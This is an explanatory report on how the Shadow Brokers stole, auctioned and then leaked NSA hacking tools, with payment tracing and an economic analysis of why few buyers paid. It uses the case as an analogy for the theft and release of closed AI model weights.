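# The Shadow Brokers auction of stolen NSA hacking tools as an analogy for the theft of AI model weights

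## What was stolen from the NSA and what stolen model weights are

The Shadow Brokers are an unidentified group of hackers who appeared in August 2016 with files stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying. They gave away a sample, kept the rest encrypted and invited bids in bitcoin for the password. By the end of May 2017 the bids had brought in 10.5 bitcoin, or roughly $24,000, according to Vice's *Follow the Bitcoin From the Shadow Brokers NSA Hacking Tool Auction*. By then the group had stopped waiting for buyers and, in April, had put the tools online for anyone to download. *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017) recounts how the makers of WannaCry, ransomware that locks a victim's files and demands payment, used one of the tools to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that May. In June the same tool helped to spread NotPetya, a destructive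 attack that began in Ukraine.

A thief who copied the weights of an advanced AI model might be in a similar position. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, counts them among an AI developer's most valuable assets. They are very expensive to produce, and it is far from clear what a thief would do with them.

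The comparison consists of three claims. A thief may find no buyer for something that was very expensive to make. The thief may then give it away to everyone instead of keeping or deleting it. That free release may do more harm than a sale would have. These claims fit the account above, but it is a single case, and observers dispute whether the group ever seriously meant to sell.

The claim about harm is the least obvious. Someone who buys a secret tool has a reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly, whereas a public download is available to every criminal at once, but also to defenders. In *Shadow Brokers Redux*, written on the day of the largest release, Weaver (2017) pointed out that publication would soon get the flaws fixed, making the tools useless to everyone, including the people who had stolen them.

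### What the tools do

A Windows computer that shares a folder with other machines on its network listens for requests for files. Suppose the part of Windows that reads these requests has a flaw, so that a request malformed in a particular way makes the computer run whatever commands the sender put in it. Code that builds and sends such a request is called an exploit. Until Microsoft learns of the flaw, the flaw and the exploit are both called zero-days, because Microsoft has had zero days to work on a fix.

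An intruder will usually want to come back, so he leaves an implant, a program that stays on the machine and lets him control it. Once Microsoft learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The exploit then fails on every machine that installs the patch but still works on the rest. Someone can also build the exploit into a worm, a program that spreads from one unpatched computer to the next without anyone opening a file.

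EternalBlue, the best-known tool in the stolen collection, is an exploit of this kind against Windows file sharing. It also shows how easily an exploit can be mislabeled a "zero-day". On the day of its release, Caudill (2017), a security specialist who kept an archive of the leaked files, took it for a zero-day and imagined panic at Microsoft. A day later he corrected himself, as Weaver also had to, because Microsoft had patched the flaw the month before.

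### The Equation Group and the stolen collection

The Shadow Brokers said they had robbed the "Equation Group". The name comes from the Russian security company Kaspersky, which in 2015 described a team of hackers more advanced than any other it had seen. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* attributes the name to the team's love of encryption algorithms and methods for disguising code. As the security news site Dark Reading noted, Kaspersky has never said that the Equation Group is the NSA. Almost all outside experts say it is, and most of them mean one NSA unit, Tailored Access Operations.

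That unit builds and deploys custom tools for breaking into foreign computer networks. Matishak (2026), in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*, credits the unit with a role in Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The NSA dropped the unit's name in a reorganisation that began in 2016 and brought it back in the summer of 2026.

The technical evidence that the files came from the Equation Group rests partly on an unusual implementation of RC5 and RC6, two related encryption methods. Both use a fixed number when they prepare a key. Most public versions add the constant 0x9E3779B9, but the Equation Group's known malware subtracted 0x61C88647, which gives the same result. Kaspersky's researchers reported in Securelist's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware* that more than 300 of the leaked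 files also used subtraction, and that they had never seen this particular RC6 code outside Equation Group malware. A reader objected beneath the post that a common compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) automatically replaces additions with subtractions, which would make the subtraction weaker evidence of the files' origin.

The attribution does not depend on that detail. Weaver (2016), in *NSA and the No Good, Very Bad Monday*, relied more on the volume and quality of the material, which included server scripts, help text and five versions of one implant framework. A tool's makers keep such files, but a victim would not find them on an infected machine. The NSA has neither confirmed nor denied that the tools were its own, according to the BBC's *Shadow Brokers move bitcoins after hacking tool auction*.

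The Shadow Brokers released the collection in parts that varied widely in value. The free sample of August 2016, 134 megabytes compressed and 301 megabytes unpacked, dealt with firewalls, the devices that stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Weaver found that it contained a large part of a system for running implants on firewalls, along with eight apparent exploits against products from Cisco, Fortinet, the Chinese company Shaanxi Networkcloud and similar makers. At least one of the Cisco exploits worked and had been a zero-day, although an attacker generally needed a foothold inside the target's network to use it. Cisco had to issue emergency patches. Weaver still considered the sample well crafted but not catastrophic.

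The encrypted file the group auctioned, which it advertised as "the best files", held exploits and implants for Linux and other Unix-family operating systems. When the password came out in April 2017, Caudill found much of the content old and of little interest, and Weaver called it underwhelming. The file did not include EternalBlue or the other Windows tools, which were a separate set. In its farewell note of January 2017, quoted in eWeek's *Hacking Group 'ShadowBrokers' Release NSA Exploits, Then Go Dark*, the group offered the passwords for "Linux + Windows" together. The failure of the original auction is therefore weak evidence of what the most dangerous tools would have sold for, because the 2016 bidders were not bidding on them.

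Those Windows tools were the core of the collection. A framework called FuzzBunch let an operator choose an exploit, point it at a target and launch it, much as security testers do with the public toolkit Metasploit. Caudill listed seventeen exploits by code name and valued the released exploits at $2 million or more. Early tests by the researcher Matthew Hickey suggested that the framework worked well and included several remote exploits. Its ease of use matters for the claim about harm because a stranger who downloads the tools needs less skill to do damage with them.

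The Windows tools came with operational files from actual break-ins. In *ShadowBrokers*, Suiche found logs, spreadsheets and slides marked Top Secret about an operation against EastNets, a Middle Eastern company that connected many banks to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders. The files contained passwords, lists of compromised administrator accounts, details of the internal network and queries for copying transaction messages out of a database. Some of the queries were reusable, but most of the other material was useful only while EastNets did not know about it. Weaver judged that any access the NSA still had was effectively lost.

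Nearly everything in the collection was years old when it appeared. The newest timestamp in the firewall sample is from October 2013, and the notes on the banks are from September 2013. These dates do not establish when the theft took place, because timestamps are easy to change and a thief could have deleted newer files before publishing. But they mean some of these exploits had stayed secret and useful for more than three years.

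Caudill also noticed that the files held no source code or training material. He took this as a sign that the thief had copied a server from which NSA operators launched attacks, without reaching the agency's internal systems. Anyone who downloaded the tools could run them, but would have had a harder time developing the next generation.

### August 2016 to June 2017

- **13 August 2016:** The Shadow Brokers post two encrypted archives, give the password to one and open an auction for the other.
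- **October 2016:** They call off the auction and ask the public to raise 10,000 bitcoin for the password, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons*.
- **31 October 2016:** They publish a second, smaller file, which lists servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into.
- **14 December 2016:** They offer single tools for direct sale on ZeroNet, a decentralised web-hosting network, according to Radware's *The Shadow Brokers went dark, the NSA weakened and exposed*.
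- **12 January 2017:** They announce their retirement and leave 61 Windows files as a parting gift; Kaspersky's products already detect 44 of them.
- **14 March 2017:** Microsoft issues the patch that stops EternalBlue.
- **8 April 2017:** The group returns and publishes the password to the auction file.
- **14 April 2017:** It releases the Windows framework and the bank files for free.
- **12 May 2017:** WannaCry begins to spread.
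- **30 May 2017:** The group says that it will sell a new batch in July to anyone who pays more than $22,000, as Fortune (2017) reported.
- **27 June 2017:** NotPetya strikes.

### Model weights

A trained language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, the software converts the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and produces a likely next fragment of a word. It then adds that fragment to the text and repeats the calculation. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them in small steps, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions become good. RAND uses "weights" for all the numbers a model learns this way.

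RAND puts the storage needed for a leading model's weights in the terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, more than six thousand times the size of the unpacked firewall sample.

Finding the right numbers is what makes the list expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, estimates that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimate covers hardware and energy for the run itself and is quite uncertain.

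It also leaves out the experiments that came before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training of models it released. A thief who takes the weights also benefits from the rest. But Epoch AI adds that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could match the result for a fraction of the original cost. A potential buyer would compare the thief's price with that smaller sum.

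Copying, by contrast, costs almost nothing, and the owner still has the original. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer, while the compressed firewall sample would have taken about a second. RAND thinks the larger size helps defenders somewhat, because a two-terabyte transfer is easier to notice or block.

To run the model, a thief needs two things besides the file, according to RAND. One is the model's architecture, the structure that determines how the numbers fit together. It is a far smaller secret than the weights, more employees know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The other is computing power. Running the model takes specialised chips but costs far less than training it. With both, a thief could use the model free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The thief would still lack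 the training data and the code that produced the weights, much as the people who downloaded FuzzBunch lacked the NSA's source code.

This concerns closed models, whose weights stay on machines the developer controls. Customers send text and receive text back, and the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. RAND leaves such models out of its study because it sees no value in guarding particular copies once the weights are public. A free release of stolen weights would put a closed model in the same position without its developer's consent.

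## How the Shadow Brokers tried to sell the tools, and what they were paid

In just over a year the Shadow Brokers tried an auction, a crowdfunding appeal, a price list for single tools and a monthly subscription. The auction and the appeal raised 10.5 bitcoin, a reliable figure because the money for both went to one public bitcoin address that anyone could check. The group may have earned more from the later sales, which used channels that outsiders could barely observe.

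### The auction

On Saturday 13 August 2016 the group invited bids for the tools in posts on Pastebin (a site for sharing plain text), GitHub and Tumblr. It then tweeted the link to media companies, according to Vice's technology site, Motherboard, which found the bidding address still empty. A later Vice article wrongly says that the auction began in September, since Fortune (2016) and the security company Sophos (2016) both wrote about it on 16 August.

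Anyone who wanted the password to the encrypted file had to send bitcoin to the published address. Whoever had sent the most in total when the bidding stopped would win, and the group would keep the losing bids too, according to IT-Online's *Hacker group wants ransom for NSA files* (2016). Economists call this an all-pay auction. If one bidder sent 2 bitcoin and another sent 3, the group would keep all 5, and only the second bidder would get the password. The first bidder could take the lead by sending 2 more, but would lose all 4 if somebody then went higher.

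Sophos noted that the group had set no closing date and would end the auction when it chose. The group also refused to say what was in the file. It had no obligation to hand over the password, and its answer to why anyone should trust it began "No trust, risk."

Motherboard's first report described the group as asking for one million bitcoin, then worth about $568 million. This was a target for all the bids combined, not the price of the file. WGBH's *Shadow Brokers Claim to Have Hacked the NSA's Hackers* (2016) put the sum at nearly a fifteenth of all bitcoin in circulation. Chernykh's *Hacking Group ‘Shadow Brokers’ Offers ‘Stolen NSA Cyber-Weapons’ for 1,000,000 Bitcoins* quotes the group's notice, which said that if the bids reached the target, the group would release "more Equation Group files, same quality, unencrypted, for free, to everyone". The group called this a "consolation prize"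 for the losing bidders.

The winning bid could therefore be tiny. On 16 August, Sophos saw about 1.6 bitcoin at the address, 1.5 of it from a single payment. If the group had closed the auction that afternoon, the password would have sold for about $850.

Reports disagree about how much of the collection the group gave away as a sample. According to IBTimes UK, the group claimed to have released around 60%, and Fortune likewise reported that 40% was still encrypted. Brave New Coin's *Hackers auction NSA cyber weapons for bitcoin* gives the free share as 40%, probably because it swapped the two numbers. SiliconANGLE's *The Shadow Brokers is now crowdfunding release of NSA hacking tools* (2016) says around 50%. The best-supported figure is 60%, but it is the sellers' own claim, and nobody could check it while the auction file stayed locked. The sample was probably a smaller share of everything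 the group had, since neither file contained the main Windows tools.

### Crowdfunding and direct sales

By 1 October the address had received 1.76 bitcoin, and the group complained in a post on Medium that people wanted its free files but had no interest in the auction. Motherboard reported the complaint but gave the asking price as $1 million, presumably a mistake for one million bitcoin.

About two weeks later the group called off the auction, declared that there were no winners and asked the public to send 10,000 bitcoin, or about $6.3 million, to the same address. In return, it would publish the password to the same file instead of sending it to one person. Contributors no longer risked being outbid, but they would be paying for something that others would get free.

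The group released its second, smaller file on 31 October, with the password "payus", and asked for more money. *NSA-Hacking ‘Shadow Brokers’ Reveal Spy-Penetrated Networks* (Hackett, 2016) reported 69 payments by then, totalling just over 2 bitcoin.

In December the group turned to selling tools one at a time. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers may be selling NSA cyber tools on new underground site* reports that someone using the name Boceffus Cleetus drew attention to the group's page on ZeroNet. The page listed tools under code names such as ENVOYTOMATO and EGGBASKET and sorted them into exploits, implants and trojans (malicious programs disguised as harmless ones). Each cost between 1 and 100 bitcoin, or about $780 to $78,000. The whole lot cost 1,000 bitcoin, a tenth of what the group had asked in return for a public release.

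Buyers could now see the price of each item and look at screenshots and some files before paying. They emailed the group the name of the tool they wanted, received a bitcoin address, paid, and were then supposed to get a download link and a password. The site also carried a file with the group's cryptographic signature, which helped buyers tell the group from an impostor but did not prove that the tools worked or that the group would deliver them. Because the group gave out the payment address by email, it could have made sales that never appeared at the public address.

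Early in January 2017 the group also put a set of Windows tools up for sale, including what looked like utilities for evading antivirus software. A few days later it announced its retirement. SecurityWeek's *Shadow Brokers “Retire” Awaiting Offer of 10,000 Bitcoins for Cache of Exploits* and Motherboard's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits* mention the Windows offer, but neither gives a price. Motherboard presumed that nobody had bought the tools. In its farewell the group said it was quitting because of the risk and "not many bitcoins". It left its request for 10,000 bitcoin open indefinitely and promised to publish the password if the money came.

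### What the bitcoin address shows

Bitcoin's public ledger records the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses of every confirmed payment, so anyone could follow the group's takings as they came in. The ledger does not record names.

| Date | What the group was asking | Received in total | Value at the time | Approximate price of one bitcoin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
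| 17 August 2016 | Highest bid; 1,000,000 BTC in total for extra free files | 1.6 BTC | Under $1,000 | $570 | WGBH |
| 1 October 2016 | The same | 1.76 BTC | $1,082 | $615 | Motherboard |
| 31 October 2016 | 10,000 BTC for publication | Just over 2 BTC | $1,400 | $700 | Hackett |
| 12 January 2017 | 10,000 BTC for publication | About 10 BTC | $7,800 | $780 | Motherboard |
| End of May 2017 | 100 units of Zcash for a month's files | 10.5 BTC | $24,000 | $2,290 | Vice |
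| August 2017 | 500 units of Zcash for a month's files | 10.489 BTC | $35,000 | $3,340 | Motherboard |

The dollar figures make the sale look more successful than it was. Between January and the end of May, the address received about half a bitcoin, but the value of its contents tripled because bitcoin's price had risen so much. Valued on the days they arrived, the payments total roughly $11,000. The coins' value rose further, to $35,000, after somebody had emptied the address, and it is unknown whether the group still held them by then.

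Most of that $11,000 came in one payment. CyberScoop's *Someone bid $9,000 worth of bitcoin for supposed NSA exploits* (2017) reports that someone sent about $9,000 on 4 January 2017, the largest deposit the address had ever received. The payment must have been around 8 bitcoin, since the total rose from about 2 to about 10.

It is unclear what the sender expected in return. The auction had ended almost three months earlier, and the crowdfunding appeal was still more than 99% short of its goal. The amount would have paid for a single tool on the ZeroNet list, so it may have been a direct purchase, with the group giving the buyer its old address. No public evidence supports this, and the group could also have sent the money itself to make the tools look in demand.

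Apart from the 1.5 bitcoin payment in August, the 68 payments made by the end of October averaged less than a hundredth of a bitcoin, or about $5 each. Hardly anyone who sent $5 can have expected to win a set of NSA tools, so the count of 69 bids greatly overstates the number of serious bidders.

Some of the small payments also led a blogger called krypt3ia to suspect that the US government was bidding. The blogger had traced them to bitcoin that the FBI seized from Silk Road, an online black market it closed in 2013. In ZDNet's *Seized Silk Road wallet payments in Shadow Brokers exploit auction*, Jonathan Levin, a co-founder of the bitcoin-tracing company Chainalysis, said that people like to send tiny sums to famous addresses, sometimes with messages attached. He thought the same person was spamming both the auction address and the address with the seized coins. That person's payments would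 link the two addresses even if the government had never sent anything.

Sophos had seen something similar in the first days, when several payments of a thousandth of a bitcoin were listed as coming from the Silk Road coins. A bitcoin payment counts only once the network has confirmed it and added it to the ledger. The network never confirmed these, and they soon dropped off the list.

At the end of May 2017, as the group published the terms of its subscription, somebody moved all the bitcoin out. The coins went through a series of new addresses in smaller and smaller amounts. Vice thought this might be a mixer, a service that shuffles coins between addresses to hide where they came from. Moving coins requires the private key to the address, a secret number that works like a password, so whoever moved them was presumably one of the Shadow Brokers, unless someone else had obtained the key.

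### The monthly subscription

The group had announced the subscription on 16 May 2017, four days after WannaCry began to spread and a month after it gave away its Windows tools. It compared the service to a wine-of-the-month club. According to a Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *Group Linked To NSA Spy Leaks Threatens Sale of New Tech Secrets* (2017), the group said it could offer exploits for web browsers, routers, phones and Windows 10. The group also mentioned data from banks and from the nuclear and missile programmes of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

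Security Affairs' *You can take Shadow Brokers Zero Day Exploit Subscriptions* (2017) reprinted the group's instructions for the first month. Subscribers had to send 100 Zcash, a cryptocurrency, during June and include an email address with the payment. In the first half of July, the group would email all subscribers a link and a password. SecurityWeek inferred from the plan for a "mass email" that everyone would get the same files. The group named security companies, governments, hackers and "high rollers" among its intended customers.

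Unlike the auction, the subscription promised files to everyone who paid, but subscribers still had to pay without knowing what they would receive. When the group published its terms, it wrote that it had not yet decided what the June files would be, but that they would be "something of value to someone", as quoted by IBTimes UK.

Zcash is harder to trace than bitcoin because users can make payments inside a "shielded pool" that hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. On 2 June the group announced in TheShadowBrokers (2017), *TheShadowBrokers Monthly Dump Service*, that it would also accept 500 Monero (XMR), another cryptocurrency designed for privacy.

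The June price was worth about $20,000 to $24,000, depending on the day and the report. For July the group doubled it to 200 ZEC or 1,000 XMR. Zcash had risen in the meantime, so SiliconANGLE (2017) valued the new price at $65,000 in Zcash but $46,000 in Monero.

*An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018), a study by University College London researchers, lists the later prices, taken from the group's blog. The group also offered a 400 ZEC option in July. The price was 500 ZEC in August, then 100, 200 or 500 ZEC in September depending on the exploits, and 500 ZEC again in October, when the group made its last blog post. At some point the group moved to two releases a month and stopped taking Monero, according to MSSP Alert's *The Shadow Brokers (TSB) Hacker Group Updates Monthly Data Dump Service*. The Zcash study dates the end of Monero payments to September.

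### Evidence of subscribers

At the end of June the group claimed to have "many many subscribers", SecurityWeek reported. There is some independent evidence that it had a few.

The first evidence came from a mistake in the Monero instructions. The group told buyers to put their email address in a field called the payment ID. It had chosen the longer kind of payment ID, which was not encrypted, so anyone could read it in Monero's public ledger. The group believed the field was nearly the same as Zcash's encrypted memo field. In *TheShadowBrokers may have received up to 1500 Monero*, the pseudonymous researcher wh1sks (2017) checked every Monero transaction from June for email addresses.

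No email addresses had appeared in May. In June wh1sks found "test@test.com", dated the day before the group announced that it would take Monero. The group was probably testing its own instructions. Three more addresses followed between 23 and 27 June, one of which contained a phrase the group was known for. If all three belonged to buyers who paid the full price, the group received 1,500 XMR, or about $66,000. Motherboard reported that by early August wh1sks had found five addresses and raised the estimate to as much as $88,000.

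These sums are upper limits for buyers who followed the Monero instructions. Monero hides the amount and the recipient, so each of the five could have sent a few cents, or sent the money to somebody else. Anyone could also have entered another person's email address. wh1sks judged that nobody could prove from the ledger that the group had earned any money. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers have allegedly already made nearly $90,000* reports that the researcher also thought it plausible that the group had paid itself to make it look as if the tools were selling.

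One of the five, who went by the name fsyourmoms, complained publicly that the group "ripped me off" by sending a single old tool that was not an exploit. If the complaint is genuine, the group had at least one paying customer.

The Zcash study instead looked for payments among deposits into the shielded pool, which hides transactions inside it but not deposits from ordinary public addresses. Someone who bought Zcash only to pay the Shadow Brokers would probably get it from an exchange and then deposit exactly the advertised price, so the researchers searched for deposits of about 100, 200, 400 or 500 ZEC. They excluded miners, the currency's founders, frequent users and anyone whose money had come out of the pool. They also grouped addresses that seemed to belong to the same user, and required the group's total deposits for the month to be within 1 ZEC of one of the prices.

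The researchers found 24 matches up to January 2018, only one from before the group's announcement in May 2017. Five matched the 100 ZEC price in May and June. They considered four of the 24 very likely to be coincidences, for example because someone had deposited 200 ZEC before the group had asked for that amount. They found no matches for September and several for the months after the group's last post. Those later deposits may have paid for old files or been unrelated to the Shadow Brokers.

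One user, who was new to Zcash and had bought most of the coins on the exchange Bitfinex, deposited 100 ZEC in June, 200 in July and 500 in August, the Shadow Brokers' exact price in each month. Three matching deposits are much less likely to be a coincidence than a single round sum. Still, Sarah Meiklejohn, a member of the team, told Motherboard only that there was "some reasonable chance" that the deposits were payments to the group.

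If they were, the subscription probably earned more than the auction and the crowdfunding appeal combined. At the values reported when the group set its prices, this one customer's payments for June and July were worth close to $90,000, more than three times what was in the bitcoin address when somebody emptied it. Motherboard suggested that the buyer, if not a criminal, could have been a security researcher, or a government trying to find out what else the Shadow Brokers had.

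## Why almost nobody paid

Governments and criminals regularly pay large sums for exploits, so a lack of demand cannot explain why the Shadow Brokers raised so little. Some of the obstacles they faced arise in any sale of secret information, and the group created others by how it ran this one.

### Judging goods that nobody can see

A buyer wants to know what a secret is worth before paying for it. The seller can prove its worth only by revealing it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, in an essay on the economics of invention.

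*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) explains why it is hard to prove to a buyer that an exploit works without giving it away. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, had spent five years at the NSA and then tried to sell exploits legally. If a seller demonstrates an exploit on his own computer, the buyer cannot tell whether the machine is rigged. If the seller attacks the buyer's computer instead, the buyer can record the traffic and copy the method.

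Even a description can give too much away. Suppose the seller says he has a flaw in a certain file-transfer program that can be exploited without a password and involves a particular kind of memory error. A skilled buyer could search the small part of the program that runs before login and find the flaw without paying. Naming the oldest affected version is also risky, because the buyer can look at what changed in that version.

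Miller suggested a way to test an exploit in person. The buyer brings fresh copies of the software and installs them on the seller's computer while the seller watches. The seller then attacks that computer over a direct cable and takes it home afterwards. This method is slow and expensive, and a seller with specially altered hardware could still cheat. The Shadow Brokers also could not use it, because they could not meet a customer without giving up their anonymity.

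The group relied on its free sample instead. The sample convinced most experts that the theft was real, but nobody had to pay for those files any more. Bidders also had to guess the quality of the Unix tools in the auction file from a sample of firewall tools. By the time the group offered a subscription in 2017, it had given up on samples. Sophos' *Hackers shelve crowdfunding drive for Shadow Brokers exploits* quotes the group's statement that the time for "I'll show you mine if you show me yours first" was over.

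Doubts about quality also lower the price of genuine goods, as George Akerlof showed in a 1970 paper that used second-hand cars as its example. Suppose half of the stolen collections on the market are worth $1 million, the other half are worthless, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer should pay at most $500,000 for any one of them. A seller who could get $700,000 elsewhere for a genuine collection will leave the market. That raises the share of worthless collections, so buyers lower their offers further. In the extreme case, only worthless collections are still for sale.

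The public auction probably made buyers more suspicious, because a thief with up-to-date exploits could have approached a broker in private. Motherboard wrote in October 2016 that the tools were likely genuine but suspected to be old, so it was unclear whether they still worked. The subscription met similar doubts. According to SecurityWeek's *Crowdfunding for Acquiring Shadow Brokers Exploits Canceled*, some people in the industry thought the group had probably already leaked everything valuable.

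### Paying first and paying to lose

A buyer who pays first may receive nothing, and a seller who delivers first may not be paid. An escrow service solves this by holding the money until it has checked the goods. Miller considered such a trusted third party crucial to the trade, but no general service of this kind existed in 2007.

The Shadow Brokers offered no escrow, and nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. Joe Levy, the chief technology officer of Sophos, pointed out that would-be subscribers would have no way to get a refund or file a complaint if the group failed to deliver.

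In the auction, bidders could also lose their money by being outbid. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the file is worth $1 million if it is genuine, there is a 50 percent chance that it is, and a bidder who offers $400,000 has a 20 percent chance of winning. The chance of winning genuine goods is 10 percent, so the expected prize is $100,000. The bidder's average gain or loss depends on when the $400,000 is due:

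| Rule | When the bidder pays | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | Always | 10% × $1,000,000 − $400,000 | −$300,000 |
| Ordinary auction without escrow | After winning, even if the goods are fake | 20% × (50% × $1,000,000 − $400,000) | +$20,000 |
| Ordinary auction with escrow | Only after winning genuine goods | 10% × ($1,000,000 − $400,000) | +$60,000 |

The same bid on the same file loses $300,000 under the Shadow Brokers' rules and gains $60,000 with refunds and escrow. Replacing the all-pay rule with refunds for losing bidders accounts for $320,000 of the difference, and adding escrow accounts for the other $40,000.

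But the all-pay rule does not explain why the bids were so tiny. In this example, a bid of $50,000 would still make money on average if it had the same chance of winning. In the standard theory of all-pay auctions, bidders respond by lowering their bids, and the seller can still earn as much on average as from an ordinary auction. The Shadow Brokers had received only about $1,100 by October 2016, although someone who saw even a 1 percent chance of getting tools worth $1 million should have been willing to risk almost $10,000.

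Almost nobody paid, partly because the auction had no closing date. The group could wait indefinitely for a better offer, so a bidder gained very little by taking the lead with $2,000. Serious buyers must also have thought that delivery was very unlikely, that the tools were worth much less than $1 million, or that paying would do them harm beyond the money spent.

### A secret that the seller keeps

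Someone who sells an exploit can keep a copy, and even a seller who deletes every file still knows how the flaw works. This matters because a vulnerability is worth most when very few people know about it, as McKinney (2007) points out in *Vulnerability Bazaar*.

A contract can require the seller to return the money if he shares the exploit with others. But the buyer would struggle to prove that he had, and many of these deals cross borders, which makes contracts harder to enforce. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities, told a reporter, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

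A buyer also had to worry about the original owner, the NSA, which had its own copy of the tools and knew from August 2016 that someone had stolen them. The agency could therefore warn the companies whose products the tools attacked. SecurityWeek cites a Washington Post report that it did tell Microsoft about the flaw that WannaCry later used.

Buyers also had a reason to wait, because the group kept giving files away and they might get the next set for free. x0rz, a pseudonymous security researcher, predicted that this would happen with the June 2017 subscription files. The group also promised every subscriber the same material, which made the subscription unattractive to a spy agency that wanted exclusive access.

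Even an exclusive exploit can lose most of its value overnight, because somebody else may find the flaw or the software's maker may patch it. Sellers therefore have to move fast. Adriel Desautels, who brokered exploit sales, told Miller that deals with the highest-paying buyers usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. The Shadow Brokers publicly offered their tools for eight months before giving them away, and throughout that time the makers of the affected products knew to look for flaws.

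### Exposure and price

The bidding address was public, so a buyer who had bought his bitcoin on an exchange under his own name risked leading investigators back to himself. The FBI was already investigating the leak, according to Reuters reporting cited by Motherboard. An intelligence service that made a large payment also risked alerting its rivals that a serious buyer had entered the auction. Intelligence services could have watched the address with a web browser, though there is no public evidence that they did. Motherboard called bidding "insanely risky" because of the attention alone.

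Price probably mattered less. Heimdal Security, which followed the group, told IBTimes UK in January 2017 that overpriced tools had driven buyers away from the earlier sales (*Shadow Brokers abandon NSA cyberweapons sale publicly leaking hacking tools*). That may be true of the tools listed at individual prices, but it cannot explain why the auction failed, because the auction had no minimum bid.

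Heimdal also noted that the group had lowered its prices for the Windows tools it offered that January. IBTimes UK reports that a batch of them was priced at 750 bitcoin, then about $585,000, and that the offer stayed open after the group's farewell. Nobody is known to have bought the batch. Caudill estimated that the exploits released in April were worth $2 million or more, so by his estimate the batch was cheap if it included them.

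### The researchers who tried to buy a subscription

One group of would-be customers explained publicly why they decided not to pay. At the end of May 2017, Matthew Hickey, who had tested the Windows tools when they were released, and x0rz began raising money on Patreon, a crowdfunding site, for the first month of the subscription. They wanted to prevent another WannaCry by reporting any zero-days in the files to the affected companies. Hickey asked Motherboard whether a tool that everyone knows about is better than one "which only your adversaries have".

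These buyers wanted the flaws fixed, so they did not need exclusive access, but they still had to worry about paying for nothing. Threatpost (2017) reports that they considered leaving the money in an open fund, which the Shadow Brokers could claim if they disclosed the flaws privately and let the researchers check the data first. This would have worked much like escrow.

Hickey also asked on Twitter whether the plan was a good idea. Of 1,841 votes, 52 percent were in favour. Some opponents objected to funding criminals, and others thought the group would publish the files anyway.

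The campaign raised $3,900 of its $25,000 goal from 40 people before its organisers cancelled it on 1 June. They had asked lawyers, police and colleagues, and the advice was "under no circumstances to proceed". Hickey also worried about getting caught between the United States and the Shadow Brokers if the group had links to the FSB, Russia's security service. SecurityWeek reports that he said he had learned of such a link, but it remains unproven.

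The campaign lasted only about two days, so it is unclear whether it would have reached its goal. But legal risk stopped the buyers even though they had a benign purpose, acted openly and had accepted that they might get nothing for their money. A security company would have received similar advice. A criminal gang or a foreign spy agency would have cared less about the law, though it would have had more reason than Hickey to fear exposure.

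### How exploits sell in private

Miller's paper describes two attempts to sell exploits to legitimate buyers. In 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program that let an attacker break in remotely. After a long dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified, he was free to sell it in July 2006. A friend with government contacts offered it to potential buyers for a 10 percent commission. One organisation bid $10,000, and another agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux.

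Miller handed over the exploit so that the buyer could test it. After two weeks without payment, he grew nervous and posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it allowed Miller to prove later that he had possessed the exploit on that date. A few days after posting it, he accepted $50,000 regardless of whether the exploit worked on that version, and a cheque arrived in September. He believed the sale had succeeded only because his personal contacts made the buyer trust him.

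The second attempt involved a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint that an acquaintance had discovered on 20 January 2007. Miller guessed that it might sell for $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company, but he received offers as low as $5,000 before he settled on $12,000. Then he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, and the deal collapsed.

Miller also recalls that in 2005 somebody put a flaw in Microsoft Excel up for auction on eBay, where bidding had reached about $1,200 when the listing came down. The PowerPoint flaw drew a private offer ten times as high. The comparison is rough, since it covers only two flaws and the Excel auction never finished, but it suggests that exploits sold poorly in public even before the Shadow Brokers tried it.

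The private market grew quickly after 2007. In *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, Schneier wrote that it had "matured substantially" since Miller's account and named large defence contractors among the companies involved.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Miller had found his flaw himself, but Peter Williams stole the exploits he sold, and a broker still paid him well. Williams, an Australian, was an executive and later the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). The department does not name the broker, but The Hacker News (2026)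 and others identify it as Operation Zero.

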